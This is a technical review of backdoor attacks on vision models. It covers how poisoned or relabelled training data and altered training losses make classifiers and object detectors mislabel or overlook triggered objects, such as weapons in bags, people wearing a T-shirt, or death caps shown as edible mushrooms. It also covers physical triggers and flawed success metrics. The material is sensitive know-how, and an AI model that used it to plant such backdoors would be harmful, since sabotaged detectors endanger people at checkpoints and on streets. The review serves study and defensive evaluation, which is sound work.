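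Adding the trigger to harmless bags is often not enough, as the toy scanner illustrates. The clean rule already gives a harmless bag a loss of only 0.049, so using the trigger as further evidence of safety would barely reduce it. A mislabelled weapon has a loss of 3.05, about 60 times as large, and so pushes the weights much harder. The attacker therefore needs harmless images that are difficult for the model to classify. If he alters a harmless bag so that the model places it halfway between a harmless item and a weapon (h = 0.5), the score is 0, the probability is 50 per cent and the loss rises to 0.69, so training can now reduce the loss substantially by using the trigger as evidence of safety.

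Abbasi and colleagues describe a version of this method by Turner, Tsipras and Madry, who made such images with either a generative model or adversarial perturbations, the small computed changes used in adversarial examples. The altered image still fits its label to a person.

With clean labels, the training data contain no weapons with the trigger, so the attacker has to hope that a clue learned on harmless bags will outweigh a real weapon. If the toy model learns to subtract only 2 points for the trigger, a weapon with the trigger still scores +1, or 73 per cent, and raises the alarm. False labels let the attacker train the model on the exact combination he wants it to misread.

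### Trigger size, position and poisoning rate

For an attacker who can only add data, the poisoning rate determines how much the backdoor counts in training. If p is the poisoning rate, the average loss over the whole dataset is:

(1 − p) × average loss on ordinary images + p × average loss on poisoned images

A higher poisoning rate gives the poisoned images more weight in training, but it also gives an inspector more of them to find and can reduce accuracy on clean images. In *BadNets*, the journal version of the 2017 paper, Gu, Liu and colleagues compared rates of 10, 33 and 50 per cent on the digits. As the rate rose, the network gave triggered images the attacker's chosen label more often, and it made more mistakes on clean images. The attack already worked at 10 per cent, which is still a very large share for an outsider to poison.

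Abad and colleagues tested more realistic poisoning rates, from 0.5 to 2 per cent. They trained 11,120 backdoored networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a collection of photographs in 200 classes. For the simplest trigger, a coloured square, they varied the size, position and colour. The square's sides were 4, 6 or 8 per cent of the image's width and height, so even the largest covered less than 1 per cent of the image. The networks were pretrained, and for three of the four network designs they retrained little more than the last layer.

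The size of the square mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one CIFAR-10 test with a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, enlarging the square from 6 to 8 per cent raised the attack's success rate against ResNet from about 40 to more than 90 per cent. In another test, the success rate against AlexNet was around 10 per cent with the two smaller squares, roughly chance level for ten classes, and up to 80 per cent with the largest. Once the square was large enough, raising the poisoning rate often made little difference.

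The best position for the trigger depended on the dataset. On the digits and CIFAR-10, small squares worked worse in the middle of the image than in the corners. On the 200-class photographs, squares worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners. The effect of colour also depended on the data, and a black square was useless in the black corner of a digit image. An attacker therefore can't assume that a trigger that works on one collection of images will work on another, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider who has no way to test the finished model.

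Networks with more capacity learned the backdoor more easily. The attack failed almost completely on AlexNet when Abad and colleagues retrained only its last layer, and it began to work only when they retrained more of the network. They conclude that a backdoor is easier to plant when the victim trains a model from scratch. Accuracy on clean images usually fell by less than one percentage point, although ResNet lost about two points on the 200-class photograph dataset at the highest poisoning rate.

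Triggers that are hard for people to see required more poisoned images. Abad and colleagues tested SSBA, which adds a different faint pattern to each image, and WaNet, which slightly warps the picture. The table lists the highest success rates for these attacks.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate 0.5% | Poisoning rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| SSBA | 50% | 90% |
| WaNet | 12% | 59% |

The coloured square reached 99 per cent at the higher rate. Xiang and colleagues report a similar trade-off in earlier research, where a visible object can work as a trigger with a few images or a few tens, while an imperceptible pattern takes hundreds. An attacker who wants to hide the trigger from a person inspecting the data may have to add it to more images.

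### What newer work has changed

Attacks published since October 2024 have added ways to plant a backdoor more than they have changed the basic objective. Yang and colleagues' BadBone adds a third term to the two sums, and HiddenLayer's ShadowLogic requires no training.

Abad and colleagues poisoned the data used to adapt clean pretrained networks and found that AlexNet barely learned the backdoor when most of its layers were frozen. That finding is less reassuring in light of BadBone, where the frozen layers already contain the backdoor. A customer who retrains only a few layers is better protected against poisoned data in their own training set, but more exposed to a supplier who plants a backdoor in the pretrained network.

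Defenders have begun to test for a wider range of backdoors. Popovic and colleagues designed their detection method for five types of trigger, including patches, colour filters and warps, and for both source-specific backdoors and those that act on every class. Two earlier methods with equally limited access to the model relied on the trigger being a patch that acts on every class. Abbasi and colleagues still judge that many older defences work poorly when the trigger differs from image to image or when the attacker has changed the model's weights directly.

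### From hazard to safe, or from car to truck

Most of the success rates above come from experiments that switch one arbitrary class for another.

| Experiment | Change caused by the trigger | From hazard to safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits | One digit to another | No |
| Gu and colleagues, road signs | Stop sign to speed limit | Nearly: the car may fail to stop |
| Xiang and colleagues | Car to truck | No |
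| Abad and colleagues | Digits and everyday objects to a target class | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Animals and vehicles to "automobile" | No |
| Ring and Divyanshu | Person to no person | Yes, if the system must detect people |

Experiments that switch arbitrary labels, such as "car" to "truck", are good evidence that a network can learn to label a weapon "safe", because training treats labels as numbers and would handle both pairs in the same way. They are less useful for predicting how often such a backdoor would work on weapons or tumours. In CIFAR-10, every class has the same number of images and the labelled object usually fills much of the picture. A knife in a suitcase may take up a small part of a cluttered image, and the trigger has to remain recognisable in the same clutter.

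Hazards are also rare in many datasets, which makes a poisoning rate misleading. Xiang and colleagues added 1,000 triggered cars to a training set with 5,000 ordinary cars, and the additions made up about 2 per cent of the whole set. If a scanner's training set had 50,000 images but only 500 of weapons, the same 1,000 poisoned images would outnumber the real weapon images two to one. An attacker might need far fewer to overwhelm such a small class, but an inspector who looked closely at the weapon images would also have a better chance of noticing them.

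## How an object detector is made to overlook an object

A backdoor in a classifier only has to change one label. An object detector makes many overlapping predictions about each image and then discards most of them. A backdoor that hides a knife has to affect every prediction that covers the knife.

### From candidate boxes to a result

Object detectors produce candidate boxes, which are guesses about where objects are in an image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of producing them. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object of any kind, then classify each region and adjust its edges. One-stage detectors, such as YOLO, compute the boxes and class scores together.

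The software drops candidates whose confidence is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the most confident box that is left. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one of them

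Suppose two "knife" boxes each measure 100 by 50 pixels, and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If their confidences are 0.91 and 0.84 and the overlap limit is 0.5, the software deletes the box with the lower confidence.

If a backdoor suppresses only the box with the 0.91 score, the other box becomes the highest-scoring one and appears in the result. To hide the knife, the backdoor has to push the score of every "knife" candidate around it below the threshold. According to *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), some newer detectors, such as DETR, work without non-maximum suppression. Researchers have planted backdoors in those too.

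An attacker can make a detector pass a hazard as safe in two ways. In a disappearance attack, the detector outputs no box for the object. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on defending detectors, defines a misclassification attack as one in which the box stays in the right place but has the wrong label. The wrong label helps a smuggler only if it names a harmless object, because a gun labelled "knife" still raises the alarm. A detector whose only classes are prohibited items has no harmless label to give, so the attacker needs a disappearance attack.

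### What altered annotations teach

Each training image has an annotation that lists the class and box coordinates of every object in it. Training raises the score for the annotated class in candidates that match an annotated box and treats the other candidates as background.

To make a detector overlook people, an attacker adds the trigger to some of the people in the training photographs and deletes their annotations. The candidate boxes around those people now count as background, so training lowers their "person" scores. People without the trigger stay annotated, so the detector learns to overlook only people with the trigger. To make the detector misclassify an object instead, the attacker keeps the coordinates in its annotation and changes the class.

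In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) tested both methods and two others on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using two standard collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC (20 classes) and COCO (80 classes). The target class was "person".

| Attack | Change to the annotations | Poisoning rate | Success, Faster R-CNN (VOC / COCO) | Success, YOLOv3 (VOC / COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 98.1% / 95.4% | 98.3% / 95.8% |
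| Regional misclassification | Relabel objects that carry a trigger as "person" | 30% | 88.2% / 62.8% | 75.7% / 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | Relabel every object in an image with one trigger as "person" | 30% | 61.5% / 47.4% | 75.7% / 48.5% |
| Disappearance | Delete the boxes of people who carry a trigger | 20% | 67.3% / 80.0% | 55.3% / 57.4% |

A generation attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, which would cause a false alarm at a checkpoint. It was also the easiest attack. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to recognise the trigger to draw a box around it. To hide a person, they say, it has to learn that the trigger cancels out the person's features.

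Chan and colleagues also checked that the trigger wasn't simply covering people up. On detectors without a backdoor, the same trigger hid fewer than 5 per cent of people. They counted a person as hidden when the confidence fell from above 0.5 to below it, but more than 80 per cent of the vanished boxes had a confidence below 0.15. An operator who lowered the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would therefore recover fewer than a fifth of the hidden people.

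Rare objects may be harder to hide. When Chan and colleagues chose sheep instead of people, the disappearance attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded only 37.2 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the shortage of sheep in the training photographs, and weapons are rare in many datasets too. However, the poisoning rate was only 1 per cent for sheep, compared with 20 per cent for people, so the low success rate could be due to the rarity of sheep, the lower poisoning rate, or both.

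The disappearance attack mostly survived further training on clean data. Chan and colleagues planted backdoors using COCO, then fine-tuned the detectors on clean VOC images. The attack still succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time with Faster R-CNN and 50.9 per cent with YOLOv3. The success rate of the regional misclassification attack fell to about 18 per cent with both detectors, which Chan and colleagues attribute to differences between the datasets. VOC's "tv" class, for example, includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO's covers only televisions.

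### When a successful attack still raises the alarm

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-examined the earlier attacks and found that some published measures made them look more effective than they were. Researchers usually count a misclassification attack as successful if the detector finds the object under the attacker's label, without checking whether it also finds it under the true label. Both labels can appear because many detectors run non-maximum suppression separately for each class, so an "umbrella" box does not delete a "knife" box in the same place.

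Suppose an attacker wants a baggage scanner to label knives as umbrellas, and sends through 100 knives with the trigger. The scanner draws an "umbrella" box around 99 of them, so the attack success rate is 99 per cent. But it also draws a "knife" box around 76 of the 100, and each of those boxes raises the alarm, so only 24 knives get through. If the scanner misses 15 knives in 100 without the trigger, the backdoor has added just nine misses.

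The 99 and 76 per cent in this example are close to what Dunnett and colleagues measured when they repeated BadDet's regional misclassification attack on FCOS, a one-stage detector. They introduced a second measure, the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their true class. The table compares BadDet with their own attack, BadDet+, on COCO.

| Detector | BadDet: attacker's label found | BadDet: true label still found | BadDet+: attacker's label found | BadDet+: true label still found |
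|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

The harm also depends on what the system does with the boxes. If the scanner kept only the most confident label for each object, it would keep an "umbrella" box at 0.93, discard a "knife" box at 0.71, and let the bag pass. A tester therefore has to measure the alarms that the whole system raises after its final filtering steps.

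Mean average precision (mAP) is a problematic measure of disappearance attacks because extra boxes and slightly misplaced boxes lower it, just as missed objects do. Average precision summarises, for one class, how many of the objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. The mAP is the mean over all classes, and a perfect detector scores 100.

A low mAP doesn't necessarily mean that most objects have disappeared. An attack by Luo and colleagues shrinks the boxes in the annotations to zero height and width instead of deleting them. When Dunnett and colleagues tried it on Faster R-CNN with COCO, the mAP on triggered images fell to 3.75, but only 44 per cent of the triggered objects had vanished. The detector still found the rest, though it often drew duplicates or added phantom boxes nearby. This is less of a problem for Chan and colleagues' disappearance figures, because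 they also counted the vanished boxes.

Trigger size also affects how many objects an attack hides. *Attacking by Aligning* describes a clean-label method that adds triggers to empty background so that the detector learns to treat the trigger as background. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, the method hid 51 to 62 per cent of objects when the trigger was the same size as in training, but only 32 to 38 per cent when they scaled the trigger to fit each object.

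### Training a detector to suppress the true class

BadDet+ adds a penalty to the detector's training loss. The penalty applies to every candidate that overlaps a triggered object closely enough:

Penalty = Σ −ln( 1 − σ(z − τ) )

Total loss = detection loss + λ × penalty

Here z is the candidate's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a cut-off the attacker chooses, σ is the logistic function, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If τ is 0, a candidate that scores 3 for "knife" adds 3.05 to the penalty, and one that scores −3 adds 0.05. Because the sum includes all the overlapping candidates, training lowers the scores of the runner-up boxes as well as the strongest one.

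The penalty only suppresses the true class. The ordinary training loss determines what replaces it, either the attacker's label or nothing. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a disappearance attack is a misclassification attack whose target label is "background". Some detectors have an explicit background class, and others treat a region as background when all its class scores are low.

On COCO, the disappearance version of BadDet+ hid 97.0 per cent of triggered objects from FCOS, 98.5 per cent from Faster R-CNN and 97.6 per cent from DINO. The mAP on clean images fell by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but from 50.4 to 44.4 for DINO, which a careful customer might notice. On a traffic-sign dataset, with the trigger in random positions, the attack hid between 84 and 92 per cent of signs, depending on the detector. On photographs of real signs with physical triggers, it hid 60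 to 85 per cent.

Only an attacker who controls the training, such as a dishonest supplier, can add this penalty. Someone who can only poison data has a harder task, because most of a detector's candidates are background and the few around triggered objects have little influence on training. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is not enough for an effective disappearance attack, but one of their own results is an exception. Simply deleting the boxes of triggered objects from the training data made 97.4 per cent of such objects disappear from DINO's results, compared with 35 to 40 per cent for FCOS and Faster R-CNN. It also sharply reduced DINO's clean mAP, from 50.4 to 38.0.

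BadDet+ was not always the better misclassification attack either. On the traffic signs, with YOLOv5 and the trigger in fixed positions, the older BadDet method left the true label on only 3.1 per cent of signs, compared with 7.5 per cent for BadDet+. An attacker who can only change annotations may therefore be much less successful against some types of detector than others.

### Blinding the detector to the whole scene

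The attacks so far mostly affect objects that carry the trigger. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that disable the whole detector when a single trigger appears anywhere in the image. Their attacker controls training and changes the loss without altering any annotations.

One version, BLINDING, trains the detector to treat every region of a triggered image as background. It also spreads each candidate's class scores evenly, so no class has high confidence. The opposite version, SPONGE, makes the detector output many false boxes. It keeps the boxes small so that they overlap less and non-maximum suppression removes fewer of them.

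| Faster R-CNN on COCO | mAP without the trigger | mAP with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 37.4 | 33.2 |
| BLINDING | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| SPONGE | 35.8 | 0.4 |

Zhang and colleagues write that BLINDING makes the detector miss most objects, but they report mAP rather than the share of objects missed. Misses probably account for most of the drop in mAP, since BLINDING is designed to avoid false boxes, but mAP doesn't measure how likely a particular person or car is to be missed.

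SPONGE would be hard to overlook because it adds false boxes and slows the detector. It increased Faster R-CNN's processing time on a fast graphics card from 77 to 754 milliseconds per image. BLINDING would also be conspicuous on a busy street, where an operator is used to seeing dozens of boxes and would see them all vanish at once. A simple program that counts boxes could raise an alert. If only one pedestrian out of twelve disappears, the detector still seems to work because the other eleven boxes remain, and the operator has to compare the boxes with the scene to notice that one is missing.

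In baggage screening, the difference could be much smaller. If the detector marks only prohibited items, most bags produce no boxes, so a blinded detector's output looks the same as the normal output for a harmless bag. An attacker who wants one weapon to pass would gain little from a more selective backdoor unless the bag also contained other prohibited items. These comparisons are inferences about what operators would see, because Zhang and colleagues did not test operators.

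Whole-scene backdoors may also leave traces in how a detector behaves on clean images. Wang and colleagues used such traces to sort 288 detectors into backdoored and clean with an average accuracy of 97 per cent, although they chose the cut-off that worked best on those same detectors.

### Detectors that search for a list of words

A conventional detector can find only the classes in its training annotations. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a text list of what to look for, such as "cat. dog. horse." It turns the image and the words into numerical features and compares them. If a region's features are similar enough to those of "dog", the detector draws a box with that label. A user can add a new object to the search by typing its name.

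Companies can adapt such a detector to their own images through prompt tuning, which learns extra numbers that the model processes together with the image and the words. It resembles the prompt learning in BadBone, where the prompt is a border of pixels. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, consider a customer who has a few hundred annotated images and pays someone else to do the tuning. Their attack, TrAP, puts the backdoor in the prompts.

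TrAP reverses BadBone, in which the supplier tampered with the large pretrained model and the customer trained a clean prompt. Here the pretrained model is clean, so inspecting its weights would reveal no backdoor. The customer could remove the backdoor by discarding the tuned prompts, but would also lose the benefit of the tuning.

TrAP minimises the usual sum of two losses while adjusting the trigger's appearance. It trains prompts for both the image and the text. On a dataset of vehicles, text prompts alone gave a misclassification success rate of only 8 per cent, probably because the trigger is in the image. Image prompts alone reached 64 per cent, and both together reached 79 per cent.

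Raj and Arora tested TrAP on Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, with six small datasets. Misclassification attacks succeeded 75 to 100 per cent of the time. The tuned detectors also performed better than the original on clean images. Their mAP rose from 61.5 to 64.9 for vehicles and from 28.3 to 48.0 for aquarium animals, so a customer who checked these results would see the expected improvement.

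The duplicate-box problem may affect the highest misclassification success rate, which was 100 per cent on the mushroom dataset. The mAP on triggered images was still 82.3, compared with 90.2 on clean ones, which suggests that many mushrooms also kept a box with the true label.

For disappearance attacks, Raj and Arora compared the target class's average precision with and without the trigger.

| Dataset | Average precision without the trigger | Average precision with the trigger |
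|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Aquarium | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| Shellfish | 58.4 | 6.9 |
| Thermal images | 63.9 | 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 80.4 | 26.3 |
| Aerial drone images | 39.8 | 35.2 |

An attack counted as successful if the trigger at least halved the detector's average precision and the detector still performed better than the original on clean images. TrAP met this standard on every dataset except the drone images.

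The researchers did not rely on the attack success rate because it was 100 per cent for almost every method, including some that had no effect. With text prompts alone, the average precision for vehicles was 78.57 both with and without the trigger, yet the success rate was 100 per cent. The success rate is the share of triggered objects that have no box with a confidence above 0.5. If tuning lowers the confidence for every bus below 0.5, all the buses count as hidden, even though the trigger did nothing. Average precision can stay high because it depends on how the boxes rank by confidence.

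The backdoor was also sensitive to wording. In the vehicle misclassification test, the attacker's label was "Bus". Changing that word in the list to "Buses" lowered the success rate only from 79 to 71 per cent, but changing it to "A Bus" lowered it to 4 per cent. A customer might therefore disable such a backdoor by accident. Raj and Arora suspect that an attacker could fix this weakness by training on several versions of each name, but they haven't tested it.

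### Death caps labelled as edible mushrooms

Most of these experiments hid or relabelled everyday objects, but Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026) relabelled a deadly mushroom in *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*. They trained YOLOv7 to recognise five mushroom species and planted a backdoor that makes it label *Amanita phalloides*, the death cap, as *Russula delica*, which they describe as edible. They added a trigger to images of death caps and changed the class in the annotations, but kept the bounding boxes.

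In the test images, the detector gave the label *Russula delica* to every death cap with the trigger and to nothing else, so recall and precision were both 100 per cent. But Dridi and colleagues do not say how many images they tested or whether any of the mushrooms also kept a "death cap" box. An app that showed both labels might still warn the user.

Overall mAP on clean images stayed at about 95 per cent, which hid a change that matters for safety. Precision for *Russula delica* on those images fell from 77.7 to 64.2 per cent, so more than a third of the boxes with that label were wrong. A customer who checked each species separately could have noticed the drop. They should also have been worried about the original detector, which got more than a fifth of its *Russula delica* boxes wrong.

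Dridi and colleagues also describe a fictional case in which a developer sabotages a mushroom app and a user dies after eating a mushroom that the app labelled as edible. In the experiment, they added the triggers to digital images and did not test whether a mark on a real mushroom would have the same effect.

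## Triggers in the physical world

Most of the triggers described so far were pixels that researchers pasted into image files. Someone who carries a trigger past a camera can't choose which pixels it will fill or how large and sharp it will look.

### What a camera does to a trigger

An object looks smaller the farther it is from the camera:

Width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

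Suppose a person wears a printed picture 30 cm wide, and the camera has a focal length of 1,500 pixels and records frames 1,920 pixels wide. The picture appears 225 pixels wide at 2 metres and 45 at 10 metres. Many detectors also shrink each frame before analysing it. If a detector shrinks the frame to 416 pixels wide, the picture is about 49 pixels wide at 2 metres and 10 at 10 metres.

A backdoor can fail when its trigger appears at a different size than it did in training. In preliminary tests for DETOUR, Liu and colleagues trained a detector to misclassify objects whenever a 50-pixel trigger was present. The attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time at that size, about 70 per cent when they doubled the trigger's width, and less than 10 per cent when they shrank it to 10 pixels.

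The trigger's position can matter just as much. Liu and colleagues trained another detector with the trigger always in the top-left corner. With the trigger there, the detector missed every object of the chosen class in 99.6 per cent of test images. When they moved the trigger across the whole image, the average rate fell to 9.7 per cent.

A flat picture worn as a trigger looks half as wide when the wearer turns 60 degrees away from the camera. Lighting changes its colours, movement blurs its edges, an arm or a bag can cover part of it, and image compression discards fine detail. An attacker can prepare the model for these changes by including them in the poisoned images, but must first guess how the picture will appear on camera.

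### Objects that people wear

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger et al. (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They photographed ten volunteers with and without the objects, taking 3,205 pictures in all. To train the model to identify anyone wearing a given object as one particular person, they labelled some pictures of other people wearing it with that person's identity. Someone on a watch list could use such a backdoor to pass for an employee.

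When Wenger and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training images, six of the seven objects triggered the backdoor at least 98 per cent of the time on one common network, and at least 81 per cent on two others. Earrings worked only 69 per cent of the time on the first network because they sit at the edge of the face, which face recognition models rely on little. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face and retrained the network, the success rate rose to 99 per cent. When they moved the sunglasses to the neck, the sunglasses' success rate fell from 99 to 81 per cent.

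Wenger and colleagues added blur, compression and noise to the test photographs. When the trigger was sunglasses or a bandana, the attack kept working even after the model's ordinary accuracy had clearly dropped. With some smaller triggers, accuracy and attack success fell together, so a picture too poor to show the trigger was often too poor to identify the face.

These tests favoured the attacker. The same ten people appeared in the training and test photographs, usually wearing the same objects, and most outsiders could not poison a quarter of a dataset. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who could supply images of only 10 of 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those images. Sunglasses still worked every time, but the success rate for white tape fell from 98 to 68 per cent.

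### Whether pasted triggers prepare a model for real ones

Photographing people with a trigger object takes time, so an attacker may prefer to paste a picture of the trigger into existing photographs. The evidence on whether the real object will then activate the backdoor is mixed. Wenger and colleagues trained models on faces with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and the real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones. In the BadDet+ experiments on traffic signs, physical triggers generally hid a smaller share of signs than digital ones.

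The faces were mostly close to the camera and well lit, and the object was always in roughly the same place. A road sign, however, can appear at many distances and angles. Synthetic training images therefore seem adequate when the real scene varies little, but less reliable when it varies a lot. A success rate measured only on pasted triggers probably overstates how often the attack would work on a street camera.

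### Accidental activation

An everyday object used as a trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, can appear in front of a camera by chance, which a pattern of random pixels almost never does. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing 26 common accessories, such as hats, scarves, masks and jewellery, and measured how often each one set off a backdoor meant for another object. More than half of the accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50 per cent of the time. Headbands and hats were among those that set it off most often.

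The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories set it off 20 per cent of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers happened to wear ordinary glasses in the clean photographs, from which the model learned that glasses alone don't change who a person is. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

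An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects, though this requires getting more images into the training set. Adding photographs of five other bandanas greatly reduced the false activations of the bandana backdoor but did not eliminate them.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that a physical trigger should be unusual enough to avoid accidental activations but common enough not to attract attention. A guard may remember a strange hat, but so many people wear plain black caps that they would activate the backdoor all day. Suppose a camera sees 10,000 people a day, 1 per cent of them wear something similar to the trigger, and half of those objects activate the backdoor. The detector would then miss 50 people a day, and somebody would probably investigate. If only one person in 10,000 wore such an object, the detector would miss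 one person every two days on average, and the operator might attribute that to ordinary error.

The trade-off is less severe for an attacker who wants a scanner to pass weapons, because if the backdoor accidentally makes the scanner report a harmless bag as safe, that report is correct. It is most severe when the detector is supposed to report every person in view.

### The T-shirt that hides its wearer

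The most detailed camera tests of a disappearance attack are in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), which covers 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. It extends the same group's *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), where they first reported the effect. The trigger was a shop-bought T-shirt with a particular colour and printed picture.

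Ma and colleagues photographed three volunteers in the trigger shirt and in similar shirts of other colours. They drew a box around everyone except the person in the trigger shirt and added 552 such images to a standard training set, where they made up about 3 per cent of the images. None of the people who wore the trigger shirt in the test videos appeared in the training images.

The tests covered three one-stage detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet) and one two-stage detector (Faster R-CNN). The videos showed rooms, a corridor, a car-park entrance and a basketball court, with people up to 10 metres away. On average, the one-stage detectors missed the person wearing the trigger in 98 to 99 per cent of frames, and their accuracy on clean images did not fall noticeably.

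Poisoned data alone hardly worked on Faster R-CNN. The average success rate was 14 per cent, but two car-park videos accounted for most of that, and the average across the other 14 videos was about 4 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how Faster R-CNN learns to propose regions. It trains on a limited sample of candidate regions from each image and picks the background ones at random. A person without an annotation counts as background, so training often skips the regions from which the detector would learn to overlook someone wearing the shirt.

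An attacker who controls the training can prevent this. Ma and colleagues annotated the wearer correctly, which guaranteed that training would use the matching regions, then switched those regions from "object" to "background". They also added a loss that made the detector's internal features for the wearer resemble those of a plain block of colour. With the same poisoned images, the average rose to 94 per cent, and clean mAP stayed at 79.8. A two-stage detector may therefore offer some protection against a dishonest annotator but not against a dishonest supplier.

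Distance and lighting affected the results most. With 502 poisoned images in the training set, YOLOv3 missed the person wearing the trigger in 86 per cent of frames. After Ma and colleagues added 50 images taken in poor light or at long distances, the figure rose to 98 per cent. In one basketball-court video, it rose from 58 to 100 per cent. An attacker who knows the site can therefore make the backdoor much more reliable by adding a few well-chosen photographs.

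The attack stopped working when the print was out of sight. In a video of people walking away from the camera, the detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames. Ma and colleagues left this video out of their averages because the trigger was not visible. In two other videos, the detectors found the wearer when they turned around. Ma and colleagues still report success rates of up to 100 per cent for both videos, so they apparently excluded those frames. A real intruder would also have to avoid detection with their back to the camera.

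The measure can also overstate the attack's success because Ma and colleagues count the wearer as hidden if no box overlaps the wearer's true position with an IoU of at least 0.5. A box around only the head and shoulders could count as a successful attack, although a guard would still see the box on the screen.

Similar shirts rarely triggered the backdoor. The detectors found people wearing the same shirt in other colours, including colours absent from the training images. Three shirts of the right colour but with different prints hid the wearer in 0, 0.4 and 14.5 per cent of frames. Ma and colleagues attribute the highest figure to the training images, which included correctly annotated examples of shirts in other colours but none with other prints.

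### After the customer retrains the detector

Ma and colleagues also simulated a customer who downloads a backdoored CenterNet and trains it to recognise two more classes, elephants and stop signs. The attack's average success rate fell from 99 to 78.5 per cent.

The effect of retraining depended on the wearer's distance from the camera. In the four videos where the wearer stayed within about 2 metres, the attack still worked in every frame. In the other 12, it worked in an average of 71 per cent of frames, with a low of 53 per cent. The customer's training had apparently weakened the backdoor enough that it needed a clear view of the shirt. Ma and colleagues tested only one detector and one retraining procedure, so other customers might weaken the backdoor more or less.

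### Triggers made from two objects

A T-shirt works as a trigger only if the camera can see its colour and print. Two newer attacks avoid this limitation by using the positions of two objects as the trigger. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) made detectors overlook people who hold an umbrella over their heads. The attack works with any person and any umbrella, provided that the umbrella's box extends beyond the person's box on both sides and the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's.

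An attacker can plant a backdoor by deleting annotations from a training set, without editing or adding any pictures. Zhao and colleagues searched the COCO training set for people and umbrellas in a particular arrangement, found 1,779 examples among its 118,287 images, and deleted the annotations of those people. The method requires a dataset that already contains such images. In their tests, the attack worked reliably only when the poisoning rate exceeded about 0.9 per cent.

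Zhao and colleagues filmed nine videos with 17,100 frames and tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on them. When the person held the umbrella steadily in position, the detectors missed the person in 99 to 100 per cent of frames on average. The attack also worked from behind, where the T-shirt had failed, and in a video with distances of up to 17 metres. When the umbrella moved, the average fell to between 95 and 96 per cent. Most of the attack failures they examined occurred when the umbrella was only just in the required position. Umbrellas just outside that position hid the person by mistake in 0.5 per cent of frames with YOLOv3 and 1.6 per cent with YOLOv8.

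The low rate of mistakes is misleading because it was measured only on umbrellas in the wrong position. Anyone who holds an umbrella in the ordinary way activates the backdoor, so on a rainy day a street camera would fail to detect most of the crowd. Ordinary accuracy tests might still not expose the fault. The detectors' mAP hardly changed, even though about 75 of COCO's 5,000 validation images would contain this arrangement if it were as common there as in the training images.

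*Phantom* (2026) uses the overlap between two objects in the image, such as a pedestrian and a car. The attacker controls training and adds a loss that makes the detector more confident about the car than about the person. When their boxes overlap enough, non-maximum suppression removes the person's box. Four recent versions of YOLO failed to detect the target object 82 to 88 per cent of the time on the COCO image dataset and 95 to 97 per cent of the time on the PASCAL VOC image dataset.

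*Phantom*'s supplement also shows the attack outdoors with real cars and pedestrians, but gives no success rate. It describes the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, yet lists high sensitivity to the trigger's size and location among the attack's limitations. The attack also doesn't work on detectors without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR. People walk past cars all the time, so this backdoor, like the one triggered by an umbrella, would soon attract attention on a busy street.

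### A mug from every angle

Liu and colleagues designed DETOUR so that a single object would work as a trigger at different sizes, positions and viewing angles. They photographed a mug from several directions, then pasted the pictures at random sizes and positions into the training images for a DETR detector. When they moved the trigger across the whole image, the detector missed objects of the chosen class in 99.4 per cent of test images, compared with 9.7 per cent for a trigger that had stayed in one corner during training. Across all six kinds of attack they tried, the averages were 91 per cent for DETOUR and 21 per cent for the fixed trigger.

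The improvement is large, but these tests also used pasted pictures. The pictures varied the mug's apparent size, position and angle, but left out the shadows, reflections and motion blur that a camera would record. For the disappearance attacks, Liu and colleagues also poisoned 70 per cent of the training images, which only someone in charge of training could do.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker needs | Success at hiding the target | Test conditions |
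|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, one-stage detectors | T-shirt | About 3% poisoned images | 98–99% of frames | 19 videos, up to 10 metres |
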